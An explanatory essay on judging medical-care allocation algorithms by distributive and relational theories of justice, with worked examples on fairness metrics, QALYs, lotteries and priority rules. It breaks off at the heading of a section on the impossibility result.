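# Distributive justice and relational fairness as ways of judging algorithms that allocate medical care

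## How algorithms allocate medical care, and what unequal treatment can mean

Hospitals, insurers and public health agencies use algorithms to help decide which patients get care that is in short supply, such as a donor kidney, an intensive care bed or a place in a programme of home visits. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns facts about a patient into a score or a category. Some are short enough for a nurse to work through on paper, while others run on computers that have processed millions of records. Because there is not enough care for everyone, all of them leave some patients with less than others, and philosophers have two broad ways of judging that inequality. Distributive theories judge it by who ends up with which benefits and burdens. Relational theories, also called socio-relational, judge it by whether people treat one another as equals and can live as equals.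 *Relational and distributive justice and fair prioritisation of healthcare resources* (Jonas, 2022) describes relational egalitarians as judging whether a society is just primarily by the social relations between its citizens, rather than by the distribution of resources, welfare, powers and opportunities.

### From data to care

Take a hospital with 600 places in a home-visit programme and 2,000 chronically ill patients who might use one. The hospital wants the places to go to patients in need, meaning those whose health will fail without the visits. Nobody knows yet who they are, which is the only reason to predict anything. (If the hospital gave places to whoever had waited longest, it could read the answer off its files.)

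The designers begin by choosing a target variable, the quantity that the algorithm will predict. Databases don't record need directly, so designers choose a measurable proxy for it, such as emergency admissions over the next year, days in hospital, or cost. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, identify three points at which patients' positions relative to one another can shift. The proxy may not follow need, as when poor patients spend less on treatment than rich ones who are equally ill. The records may not follow the proxy. And the predictions may not follow the records, for instance because the world has changed since the hospital collected its data. A distortion at one point carries through to the next unless somebody corrects it or another distortion cancels it. The gap between need and its proxy is especially hard to detect because there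 is no record of need to compare the proxy with.

The model's inputs include age, diagnoses, blood results, past visits and possibly postcode, sex or race. A machine-learning procedure uses data on past patients with known outcomes to fit a function that predicts the target from these inputs. For a new patient, the function produces a score, often a probability. Webb (2025), in *Healthcare Resource Allocation, Machine Learning, and Distributive Justice*, identifies four places where questions of justice enter a model: the target variable, the inputs, who is included in the datasets, and the social and technical setting in which people use the result.

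A hospital needs an allocation rule to turn patients' scores into decisions about who gets care, such as a home visit. A threshold rule offers care to everyone above a set score. A ranking rule starts with the highest score and stops when the places run out, so a patient's chances depend on who else is on the list. Lowering a threshold misses fewer patients who need care but produces more false alarms. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Pooled results from four studies of adult emergency departments showed that a model would score a patient who deteriorated or needed critical care above one who did not about 87% of the time. That figure does not determine where to set the threshold. When they modelled particular thresholds, they projected 12 to 38 fewer missed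 cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 additional false alarms. These are projections from assumptions, not observed outcomes, but they illustrate the choice involved. How many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient is a moral question that more data will not answer.

The tools themselves vary a great deal:

- Fixed point scores add up points that experts have assigned to a few facts, such as breathing rate or time on a waiting list.
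- Machine-learning models derive their weights from past records, and most American hospitals had some predictive model in their records system by 2024.
- Decision models attach a probability to each of a set of triage categories; Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 of them, and the best placed 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly.
- Language models answer in free text, and Bontrup notes that laypeople increasingly turn to them for triage advice. In the survey behind Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in their records system, for any purpose.
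- Voice agents answer the telephone. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

Often an algorithm's score goes to a person, who decides what care the patient gets. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation in which triage nurses working with an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. An algorithm can also decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. At a 5% error margin, Bontrup's best model could decide for or against an emergency for about half of users. Human review can also be a legal safeguard. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes a pilot in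 six American states in which private firms, invited to use AI, review requests for treatment under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. A clinician must review every denial, but the firms can earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay, so we can't infer much about how the decision goes from the presence of a human reviewer alone.

### Fair predictions and just rules

A patient who is denied a place can complain that the hospital got her score wrong, or she can accept every score and complain that the hospital gave its places to the wrong sort of patient. Kuppler and colleagues separate these issues by distinguishing a prediction step, which produces an estimate from a person's observed features, from a decision step, which turns that estimate into a yes or a no. They call a prediction algorithm fair if it satisfies a well-justified definition of fairness, and an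 allocation rule just if it approximates a well-justified principle of distributive justice, such as need or efficiency. The definition of fairness they favour, error fairness, requires prediction errors to be statistically independent of all the candidates' features, including unobserved ones. They admit that nobody can fully check this and offer it as a goal.

Their main example is a bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay. This may be just if repayment is a sound measure of desert, but refusing a particular woman is still unfair if the algorithm systematically underestimates how often women repay. The home-visit programme could likewise follow a good rule ("neediest first") but use a score that understates the need of people who rarely see a doctor. Conversely, the scores could be equally accurate for everyone while the hospital gives the places to the healthiest patients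 because they are cheap to visit.

Because Kuppler and colleagues separate prediction from allocation, they want the score to show a group as sicker if past discrimination has made it sicker, and they leave any correction to the allocation rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes scholars who think one cannot assess a prediction apart from its likely use. A false alarm that sends someone to prison is a serious wrong, while the same false alarm might do no harm if it led to an offer of helpful services. These scholars seem right that the importance of an error depends on its consequences. The distinction is still useful, however, because a hospital has to know whether to repair its model or its rule.

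The two-step account is also difficult to use for relational theories, because it defines justice at the decision step as distributive. A complaint about being treated with contempt, or about never having had a say, therefore doesn't clearly belong to either step. Kuppler and colleagues come closest to addressing such complaints when they require an institution to be able to defend its principle rationally to every candidate it affects.

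### Five senses of unequal treatment

"Unequal treatment" is most useful as a neutral phrase for any difference between people or groups in the facts an algorithm uses about them, the results it produces or the care that follows, whether or not the difference is unfair. *Not all biases are bad*, an article on machine learning in radiology, similarly distinguishes inequality from inequity. A gap in life expectancy is an inequality if it arises because one group likes risky sports and the other prefers hiking, but an inequity if it arises from dirty water or poor access to health care. The word "bias" blurs this distinction because common definitions of algorithmic bias already assume some account of distributive justice, as *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* points out.

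Unequal treatment can mean that an algorithm uses different inputs for different patients. It might take race or sex into account, or have ten years of records for one patient and two visits for another. Deleting sensitive facts does not make treatment equal, because other inputs, such as postcode, can carry much of the same information. Deleting them can also do harm. Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, note that biological differences between the sexes can affect how well a drug works, so leaving sex out may make predictions worse. Relational theorists consider inputs early in their assessment, because sorting people by race may itself mark some of them as lesser. For most distributive theorists, inputs matter because of the care they lead to.

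An algorithm may give two equally ill patients different scores. Giovanola and Tiribelli cite heart failure risk scores that wrongly classed Black patients as needing less care. A score that uses past spending to measure need can have the same effect. A distributive theorist who thinks care should follow need will start with cases like these, because the score determines the patient's place in the queue.

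Error rates may differ between groups even when no single score looks suspicious. For example, melanoma may be harder to identify in images of dark skin. Drawing on earlier work on machine learning in medicine, Giovanola and Tiribelli describe how different kinds of errors cause different harms. A missed patient loses the chance of care, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If alerts for one group are often wrong, clinicians may learn to ignore them for that group. Distributive theorists count these harms as burdens and ask who carries them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a reading on which a lopsided balance of errors is evidence that the decision-maker cares less about one group than another, which is much closer to a relational complaint.

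The most visible difference is that one group gets a larger share of the places for care. Distributive theorists look at this first, but few would judge an allocation by shares alone, because unequal shares may be exactly right when needs are unequal.

Finally, people may differ in standing or in the respect they receive. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) connects relational equality to an existing distinction between allocative harms, where someone loses a good, and representational harms, which lie in how people are portrayed. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes Dutch risk scores for childcare benefits that relied on the prejudiced assumption that ethnic minorities and poor people were more likely to commit fraud. On a relational view, relying on that assumption is unjust regardless of how it affects anyone's benefits. In health care,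 standing also includes having a voice. Giovanola and Tiribelli list cases in which protected groups have no input into how a model is built or judged, and others in which patients with good historical reasons for mistrust avoid care or withhold information. The hospital then has worse data about those patients, so a failure of respect can later lead to a difference in error rates.

### Three statistical criteria

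Computer scientists have turned some of these differences into measurable criteria. Suppose the hospital's 2,000 patients are split equally between two groups, X and Y, and need is twice as common in Y. The hospital fills its 600 places by flagging the patients with the highest scores.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In need | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged | 200 | 400 |
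| Flagged and in need | 150 | 300 |
| Flagged but not in need | 50 | 100 |
| In need but not flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who are in need) | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (share of patients in need who get a flag) | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate (share of patients not in need who get a flag) | 6.25% | 16.7% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are in need | 6.25% | 16.7% |
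| Share of the group flagged | 20% | 40% |

A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the predicted outcome equally often in every group. If "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only two scores, the example meets this condition only for flagged patients, so it is not calibrated. Flagged patients have a 75% chance of being in need in either group, which satisfies a narrower condition called predictive parity. Among unflagged patients, 50 of 800 are in need in X and 100 of 600 in Y. A doctor who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would be wrong more than two and a half times as often about patients from Y.

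Error rate parity means equal rates of false positives, false negatives or both. The false negative rate is the share of patients in need whom the algorithm misses, and it is 25% in each group. The false positive rate, as standardly defined, is the share of people not in need (800 in X and 600 in Y) whom the algorithm flags, and it differs widely between the groups. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry instead divides false positives by everyone flagged, which would give 25% for both groups.) When need is more common in one group, an imperfect algorithm cannot have both predictive parity and equal rates of both errors.

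Demographic parity means that the same share of each group is selected, so selecting 20% of X and 40% of Y violates it. To satisfy it with 600 places, the hospital would have to flag 300 people in each group. Even with perfect predictions, at least 100 places in X would then go to people who did not need them, and at least 100 people in Y who needed a place would not get one.

Which of these gaps is objectionable depends on what happens to flagged patients. If they get home visits, the higher false positive rate in Y means that more of its healthier members get a small extra benefit, and any grievance belongs to X. If they get an invasive test, the grievance belongs to Y, even though the numbers are the same. The numbers are accurate only if the hospital can find out afterwards who was really in need. If its records track a poor proxy, the table describes that proxy rather than need.

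### Who gets what, and how people stand to one another

A distributive theorist looks at who gets what in the table and asks whether that allocation is good. Across the two groups, 150 people in need got no visits, while 150 others got visits they did not need. The theorist asks whether the hospital could have done better, and whether it should count places, years of healthy life, or something else. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, citing the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, observes that most of the statistical criteria come from this way of thinking.

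A relational theorist asks how people stand in relation to one another, and the table shows almost nothing about that. Two hospitals could produce identical figures even if one explained its decisions, let patients contest them and let people from Y help choose the target variable, while the other did none of this and treated flagged patients as difficult.

The two questions are distinct, but their answers may be linked. *Does Distributive Inequality Cause Relational Inequality?* sorts the links that philosophers have proposed into four. Unequal shares may cause unequal standing, or the reverse. An unequal distribution may itself express inferior status, without any causal step. Pursuing distributive equality may damage relations between people if it means holding them responsible for their choices, for example by asking whether a patient brought an illness on himself. Finally, people may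 have to decide together, as equals, what counts as an equal distribution in a given setting. The hospital then could not know whether its 600 places were equally distributed until its patients had helped to decide what that meant.

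## Distributive principles for scarce medical care

A distributive theory has two parts, a currency and a rule. The currency is what is compared between people, such as years of life, health, welfare or opportunity. The rule determines how to choose between patients based on those comparisons, for example "produce as much as possible" or "help whoever has least". People who share a rule can still disagree about a patient because they use different currencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health* (2008) describes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's argument that someone in poor health may have more friends than a healthier neighbour, or have achieved more, and so be better off overall. Someone who counts only health will think the sicker person has grounds for complaint, while someone who counts well-being may not. Judgments also depend on whether one counts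 what people have today or what they get over a whole life.

Much of the work on health care measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls between. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, cite a British measure that rated life with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85, so ten such years equal 8.5 QALYs.

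Suppose a hospital has one course of a treatment and four patients who could use it. All four were in full health until now, and the doctors know exactly what would happen to each of them.

| Patient | Age | Untreated | Treated | QALYs gained | Lifetime QALYs, untreated | Lifetime QALYs, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Dies now | 12 more years | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| B | 55 | 5 more years | 25 more years | 20 | 60 | 80 |
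| C | 72 | Dies now | 10 more years | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| D | 45 | Dies now | 30 more years at a quality weight of 0.6 | 18 | 45 | 63 |

### The greatest total benefit

A hospital that maximises total benefit gives the treatment to whoever would gain the most QALYs. Here that is B, who would gain 20. The result depends heavily on the quality weight for D's condition, because D would gain 30 years of life and B only 20. If that weight were above two-thirds, D would get the treatment.

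Chappell (2015), in *Against “Saving Lives”*, argues that we should generally maximise QALYs when care is scarce. The argument's first premise is that we should generally prevent the greatest total harm to patients or give them the greatest total benefit. The second is that QALYs are the best measure we have of those harms and benefits. Chappell thinks maximising QALYs treats people as equals because it gives the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. On this view, a patient who would have lived another twenty years loses more by dying now than one who would have lived another five.

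Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, thinks the argument moves too quickly from choices within one life to choices between lives. Suppose a health service can either give six people one more year each or give one man, George, seven more years. Even if all six would prefer seven more years to one for themselves, that does not commit them to dying so that George can have his seven. Harris would save as many lives as possible, because he thinks each life counts equally.

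Chappell replies that saving a life only postpones death, and that some postponements are much longer than others. He argues that treating one extra year for one person as equal to twenty for another gives the first person's interests far too much weight. He borrows an example that Harris quotes with approval, in which one child is dying of a disease that makes another merely uncomfortable. A parent who flips a coin for the last dose of medicine isn't showing the children equal concern. The argument seems to defeat the claim that all life-saving treatment is equally valuable. It leaves open whether a year should count for more when it goes to someone who has lived few years, and Chappell allows that it might.

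### Equal chances

A simple lottery gives each of the four patients a 25% chance. It needs almost no information, is hard to corrupt, and reflects the idea that people of equal moral status have equal claims. *Lottery or Triage?* argues that the case for lotteries is strongest when patients have equal needs. In such cases the alternatives are often first come, first served or a doctor's referral, and both may widen existing health gaps.

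The philosopher John Broome has the most developed account of why a lottery is fair. He defines a claim as a reason for giving someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person, and he holds that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that when two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, the only perfectly fair outcome is for neither to get it. That would usually be a terrible waste, so the benefit of treating one of them outweighs the unfairness. A lottery restores some of the lost fairness because it gives the two equal treatment in the procedure, though not in the result.

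If patients' claims differ in strength, Broome thinks their chances of treatment should differ too. If the strength of a claim is measured by the QALYs the patient stands to gain, A would have a 20% chance, B 33%, C 17% and D 30%. This lottery would produce about 16 QALYs on average, four fewer than treating B outright. However, Broome's theory does not settle what patients have a claim to. If sick people have a claim to treatment simply because they are sick, all four chances should be equal, but if they have a claim to a reasonably long life, A's claim is the strongest.

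The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger. If your life matters a thousand times more than my finger, a weighted lottery would give me one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and Hooker doubts that I should have even that. Piller replies that fairness, as Broome understands it, applies to results as well as chances. When one claim is vastly stronger, leaving it unmet would be so unfair that the doctor should satisfy it directly, and weighted lotteries are for claims that are close in strength.

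Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* offers a partial answer: claims rest partly on an institution's own criteria, which tend to sort people into a few categories instead of along a continuous scale. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* reports on a lottery for 450 doses in a health system with 35 institutions. Compared with an unweighted lottery, it gave a larger share of the doses to people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods and gave Black patients a better chance of an offer, though they were less likely than White patients to accept it. The system's weights were workable, but this doesn't show that they were the weights fairness requires.

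### Urgency

Under a rule of urgency, often called "sickest first", the doctor treats whoever has the worst prospects without treatment. A, C and D will all die now, so the rule excludes B, and the doctor would need a lottery or another principle to choose among the other three. Emergency departments largely follow this rule. It fits the strong duty people feel to rescue someone in immediate danger, and it is also practical, because patients who can wait may recover by themselves or the hospital may be able to help them later.

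That practical argument holds only if the shortage is temporary. B will be dying in five years, and if the treatment is still scarce then, saving B will mean letting someone else die. Persad and colleagues therefore call urgency "inherently flawed" when scarcity is lasting, because how sick a patient is today is then morally arbitrary. Allocating by urgency also takes no account of how much good the treatment will do.

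Two philosophers who defend urgency replied that a doctor who ignores who is sickest seems to ignore medical need, and that it would be unfair to turn away a patient in pain because her life had otherwise gone well. In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) answer that this assumes, without showing, that the patient who is sickest now has the greatest need. They would treat everyone if supplies allowed. The dispute matters more for donor organs, which are always scarce, than for a temporarily crowded emergency department, where most patients can safely wait.

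### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians add up benefits as maximisers do, but they count a benefit for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. To apply this to the four patients, we need a function that rises more and more slowly as lifetime QALYs increase. The square root is one. For each patient, take the square root of lifetime QALYs with treatment and subtract the square root without it:

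- A: √42 − √30 ≈ 1.00
- B: √80 − √60 ≈ 1.20
- C: √82 − √72 ≈ 0.57
- D: √63 − √45 ≈ 1.23

D now comes just ahead of B, but the ranking depends on the function chosen. With logarithms, A and D tie because treatment multiplies each one's lifetime QALYs by 1.4. A comes first if the function bends more sharply than the logarithm.

*Why Health-Related Inequalities Matter and Which Ones Do* (Voorhoeve 2020) illustrates the appeal of such weights with a case. Aisha and Ben are ten years old and have the same serious mobility impairment, which without treatment would leave each with a lifetime well-being of 40. One treatment would raise both to 50. Another would do nothing for Aisha but would cure Ben, raising him to slightly over 60. The second produces more total well-being, yet it seems wrong to leave Aisha so far behind for so small a gain. Voorhoeve explains this by the unfairness of the inequality.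 A prioritarian reaches the same verdict by saying that ten points matter more to a child at 40 than to one at 50.

Voorhoeve's companion case is awkward for prioritarians. Chia, also ten, is the only patient. She can have a treatment that will certainly bring her to 50, or a gamble that is equally likely to leave her at 40 or bring her to slightly over 60. The gamble is better for her on average, and no one else is affected, so Voorhoeve thinks the doctor should choose it. But the numbers are the same as in Aisha's case, so prioritarians who apply their weights to final outcomes must refuse Chia the gamble for the same reason they help Aisha.

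Prioritarians can respond by weighting each person's expected well-being before anyone knows the outcome. Chia then gets her gamble, and Aisha still gets her treatment. The drawback is that prioritarians no longer object to unequal outcomes as long as everyone's prospects were equal.

### Maximin and the difference principle

Maximin, the extreme case of concern for the worse off, is the rule of choosing the option under which the worst-off person does as well as possible. Under this rule the doctor treats A, because the patient with the fewest lifetime QALYs then has 42, whereas A dies with 30 if she treats anyone else.

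Maximin is closely associated with the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits inequalities in income and in authority at work only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least well off. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it. He thought they would choose principles that protect the worst position, because any of them might end up there and the stakes would be too high to gamble.

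Among patients, maximin would still give A the treatment if it added one week to A's life instead of twelve years, even though B would lose twenty years. That result is alarming, but Rawls could fairly reply that he never meant his principle for such choices. As Persad and colleagues note, he thought it appropriate to rank principles strictly for the basic structure of society, but not for distributing particular resources. The difference principle may help a good deal in judging the wages and working conditions that made these patients ill, but it was not designed to choose between them in hospital.

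### Enough life

Sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough. One precise version of this view is to bring as many people as possible up to a threshold. If the threshold is 70 lifetime QALYs, B gets the treatment, because it would lift only B above the threshold.

The best-known version in health care is the fair innings argument, a metaphor from cricket. Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, takes seventy years as a fair share of life. On his view, everyone who hasn't reached seventy should have an equal chance of doing so, and years beyond that are a bonus that older people may have to forgo if someone younger needs saving. His rule excludes C and gives A, B and D equal chances, unlike the headcount, which favours B. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling behind the argument that people who miss a normal span of health have been cheated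 and people who exceed it are living on borrowed time.

Harris raises a serious difficulty with the threshold of seventy. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis machine. Both are below the threshold, so they should toss a coin. But the 30-year-old can complain that forty years is a much fairer innings than thirty, and that she should have the chance to reach forty too. Younger patients can always say this to older ones, so the threshold could fall towards zero. Harris considers the reply that a threshold can matter without every step towards it mattering. If an average runner needs seven minutes for a mile, allowing four minutes is no fairer than allowing three, since neither is enough to finish. He is only half persuaded, because people value how long they live as well as reaching the threshold. He ends by leaving "old age" vague and applying the rule only when reasonable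 people would have no doubt who is near it.

Sufficientarians also have to decide which people below the threshold to help first. B is the only patient who would cross it. D would gain the most, 18 QALYs against 12 for A and 10 for B, and A is furthest below the threshold. If we count years of life rather than QALYs, D would cross it too, at the age of 75. Critics also ask why inequalities above the threshold should not matter. A sufficientarian can answer by adding separate principles for people above and below it, but the theory then relies only partly on the threshold.

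### Health as a condition of opportunity

The philosopher Norman Daniels begins from Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls applied mainly to education and jobs. Daniels argues that disease and disability also reduce the range of lives a person can reasonably hope to lead, so a society that owes its members fair opportunity must provide all of them with comprehensive health care, including public health measures.

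Medical care alone will not make health equal, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study that followed some 18,000 male British civil servants, all with stable jobs and free health care, and found that death rates fell with each step up in job rank. Daniels thinks Rawls's principles happen to cover the main social causes of such differences. The difference principle governs income and the organisation of work, fair opportunity governs schooling and early childhood, and equal liberty governs political participation. In his view, a society that followed these principles would reduce health inequalities as far as justice requires, and any that remained would be just.

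Sudhir Anand and Fabienne Peter find a tension in Daniels's theory. He argues for health care on the grounds that fair opportunity protects health itself, but when he discusses income, he accepts the health gaps that result from permissible income differences. Later Rawlsians have tried to repair the theory by treating the social conditions for health as a good in their own right. Jayna Fishman and Douglas MacKay would arrange those conditions to most benefit people with the worst health prospects, and would prioritize this over both opportunity and income. Johannes Kniess would let voters decide how to trade health against other goods.

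Daniels's theory is of limited help to the doctor with one course of treatment. It explains why all four patients are owed care, and perhaps why the hospital should have had more of the treatment. Daniels also argues that because everyone grows old, a prudent person sharing out life-saving care over her own lifetime would put more of it in the early years, to improve her chances of reaching old age. That counts against C, but it gives the doctor no way to weigh A's youth against the much longer futures of B and D.

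### Luck and choice

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for people to be worse off than others through brute luck, meaning things outside their control such as genes or a poor childhood. They accept inequalities that result from voluntary and informed choices as just. This view explains why a child born with a heart defect seems to have a complaint that an injured mountaineer lacks.

Suppose smoking caused B's illness. Someone maximising QALYs would still treat B, because the cause of the illness doesn't change the 20 QALYs. A simple luck egalitarian would say that B's claim is weaker than those of patients who did nothing to cause their illness, and would treat one of them instead.

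Shlomi Segall has a more precise rule, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia. It gives priority first to people who have put more effort into looking after their health, then, among those who have made equal efforts, to whoever is in worse health. If we measure health by lifetime QALYs without treatment, and all four patients have been equally careful, the order is A, D, B, C. B's smoking puts B last, behind a 72-year-old, but A still gets the single treatment. If A had been the smoker, the treatment would have gone to D.

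Many people recoil from leaving a smoker to die, and Elizabeth Anderson makes this "abandonment of negligent victims" a major objection in her relational critique of luck egalitarianism. Some luck egalitarians reply that smokers who get cancer have had bad luck compared with smokers who don't, so a cigarette tax should spread the cost of their treatment across all smokers. That is reasonable when money can buy more care, but a tax can't produce a second course of treatment for B this afternoon. Segall accepts that fairness, as he understands it, does not protect B, and appeals instead to a separate duty to meet basic needs. But all four patients have a basic need, so this duty doesn't determine B's priority among them.

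B may also not have chosen to smoke in the sense that would make B responsible for it. Kniess argues that people are not responsible for unhealthy choices they make under unjust disadvantage, and Neil Levy argues that poverty can weaken people's capacity to choose well. Eric Cavallero points out that society can detect some risky habits, such as smoking, but not others, such as handling stress badly. This is a particular problem for an algorithm that uses medical records, because lowering the scores of recorded smokers would penalise B but not patients whose bad habits no doctor had written down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now accept the luck egalitarian view of unhealthy behaviour without substantial qualifications.

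### Combining principles

Most writers on the subject want to combine several principles, since each leaves out something that seems to matter. Persad and colleagues examine eight simple principles and distinguish insufficient ones from flawed ones. An insufficient principle, such as maximising life-years, ignores something relevant, but other principles can make up for that. A flawed principle relies on something irrelevant, so any system that includes it is flawed too. They reject first come, first served because it favours people with the money and connections to reach the queue early, and they reject urgency for the reason already given. They raise both objections to the points systems that allocated American organs in 2009, which combined waiting time, urgency and prognosis.

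Persad and colleagues propose a "complete lives system" with five elements: youth, prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries between roughly equal candidates and, in public health emergencies only, a person's usefulness in saving others. Priority is highest between about 15 and 40. Infants rank below adolescents, who have already received years of care and education and have formed plans that need a full life to carry out. The system does not weight years of life by their quality. It would probably favour D, who would live to 75, over A, who is younger but would die at 42 even with treatment. In their 2010 reply, Persad and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a choice between 18-year-olds, giving the organs to the only one who could reach 70. *Against Exclusive Survivalism* (2021) likewise defends counting early death and lost future years alongside the number of lives saved.

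Any such system needs weights. Imagine a score that adds the QALYs a patient would gain to *w* times the number of years by which the patient's untreated life would fall short of 70:

- A scores 12 + 40*w*
- B scores 20 + 10*w*
- C scores 10
- D scores 18 + 25*w*

B has the highest score when *w* is below about 0.13, D when it is between 0.13 and 0.4, and A when it is above 0.4. Someone who cares only about total benefit will set *w* at zero, and someone who cares only about people who have had little life will ignore the QALYs gained. Neither principle gives a reason to choose 0.2 over 0.5, because each ranks patients on its own scale and neither includes a rate for converting between the two scales.

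Designers can avoid weights by putting the principles in a strict order, so that the second matters only when the first produces a tie. But then a small difference on the first principle overrides even a large difference on the second. If total benefit comes first, B is chosen over D because B would gain two more QALYs, even though D would die at 45 and B at 60. Comparing ratios instead of amounts can also go wrong, though it looks more neutral. Persad and colleagues test a rival formula of this kind on a choice between saving two people for thirty years each and eighty people for a week each. The formula favours the eighty because they are 40 times as many people, while the two would gain about 37.5 times as many years.

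Persad and colleagues describe their system as guidance and give no exact weights. They rule out giving one principle five or ten times the weight of another, since that would amount to using one principle alone. Voorhoeve reports that a Norwegian committee proposed allowing a healthy year for people with poor lifetime health to cost up to three times as much as one for people with good lifetime health. If A's years counted three times as much as B's, A would lead by 36 to 20. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* reports a survey of 96 students in Norway on how they would balance QALYs gained against helping people with few lifetime QALYs. Surveys like this can show which weights people would accept, though people may accept unfair weights. A committee of doctors can judge the balance case by case, but the designers of a points score have to choose a number for *w*, and leaving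 the term out sets it to zero.

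## Turning a distributive principle into a test for an algorithm

A hospital that has chosen a distributive principle still has to find out whether its algorithm follows it. This is difficult because the principles compare individual patients, while the usual statistical criteria compare groups. Early proposals for health care largely did not address this difference.

### Three options for health care

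In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018), Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues offered hospitals three aims: equal outcomes, equal performance and equal allocation. They considered equal outcomes the most important. The weak form of this aim is that every group benefits about equally from the model, and the strong form is that the model also narrows any existing gap in health. Since a hospital often can't tell in advance how a model will affect patients' health, they added the other two aims, which the hospital can check before using the model.

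Equal performance means that the model is equally accurate for each group. Rajkomar and colleagues choose the measure of accuracy according to the harm the hospital wants to avoid. The hospital should equalise sensitivity across groups if missed patients are the main danger, false positive rates if false alarms lead to harmful procedures, and precision if staff might start to ignore alerts about one group.

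Equal allocation means demographic parity, perhaps after adjusting for relevant differences. Rajkomar and colleagues recommend it when the records don't reliably show who needed care. Suppose doctors used to send too few Black women with chest pain for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure for finding blocked arteries. A model that predicted those past decisions perfectly would be rated as accurate even though it missed women who needed the procedure. The hospital could lower the model's threshold for Black women until it triggered alerts to the catheterisation team at the same rate for each group, though some of the extra alerts may be false alarms.

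These aims are practical, but they don't settle who should get care. Another of their cases, based on work at University of Chicago Medicine, is a model that identifies patients who could go home soonest, so that case managers can prevent delays. If living in a poor or mainly Black neighbourhood predicts a longer stay, the model will direct the help to richer, mainly White patients. Checking for equal allocation would expose the imbalance, but the hospital would still have to decide whether being nearly ready to go home is a good reason for getting help.

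### From a principle to a criterion

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, write each distributive principle as a rule of the form "give a person this much of the resource if and only if she has attribute Y". The principle determines what Y is, and the algorithm has to predict it. For a sufficientarian, Y is having less than enough without the resource. They argue that prediction errors should be spread evenly because nobody deserves or needs a higher chance of error. Most fairness criteria in use are less strict. Equal sensitivity, for example, allows errors to be more common among people in need than among everyone else. They conclude that meeting the usual criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient for distributive justice.

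Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give the group criteria a different job. No real system produces exactly the distribution that a theory calls for, so some people will get less than they should, and these shortfalls may fall mostly on one group. Hertweck and colleagues call that structural injustice, in a narrower sense than usual, since they look only for what a system's own data can reveal. Their proposal, "approximate justice", has four steps:

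1. Choose a theory of distributive justice and the benefit it counts.
2. Work out what each individual would get if the system followed the theory perfectly.
3. Measure how far the actual distribution departs from that ideal.
4. Check whether the departures affect some groups more than others.

An egalitarian wants equally deserving people to get the same benefit. The third step could use the variance in benefits, and the fourth compares the groups' averages. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a class in which everyone deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to every member of one small group. The variance is low because the group is small, but comparing the averages shows the difference between the groups. Conversely, a bank that decides each loan by tossing a coin treats equally creditworthy people very unequally but favours no group.

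In the third step, a sufficientarian counts the people who remain below the threshold, and in the fourth, checks whether the same share of each group is above it. Requiring each group's average to be above the threshold is not enough, because the average may be above it even if 95% of the group are starving and the other 5% are very rich.

Maximin needs a different measure because we can only tell whether a distribution satisfies it by comparing the available alternatives. Hertweck and colleagues would look at the worst-off 5% of people, so that the result doesn't depend on one outlier. To compare groups, they suggest checking either that members of each group are equally likely to be in that 5%, or that the worst-off 5% of each group are equally well off. Helping only the group with the lowest average would neglect very badly off people in a prosperous group.

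The fourth step compares groups for equality even when the chosen theory gives equality no value of its own. A sufficientarian might reasonably question this. Hertweck and colleagues allow her to require a minimum for each group instead, and they leave open the moral question of how to weigh the third step against the fourth when the two conflict.

### The impossibility result

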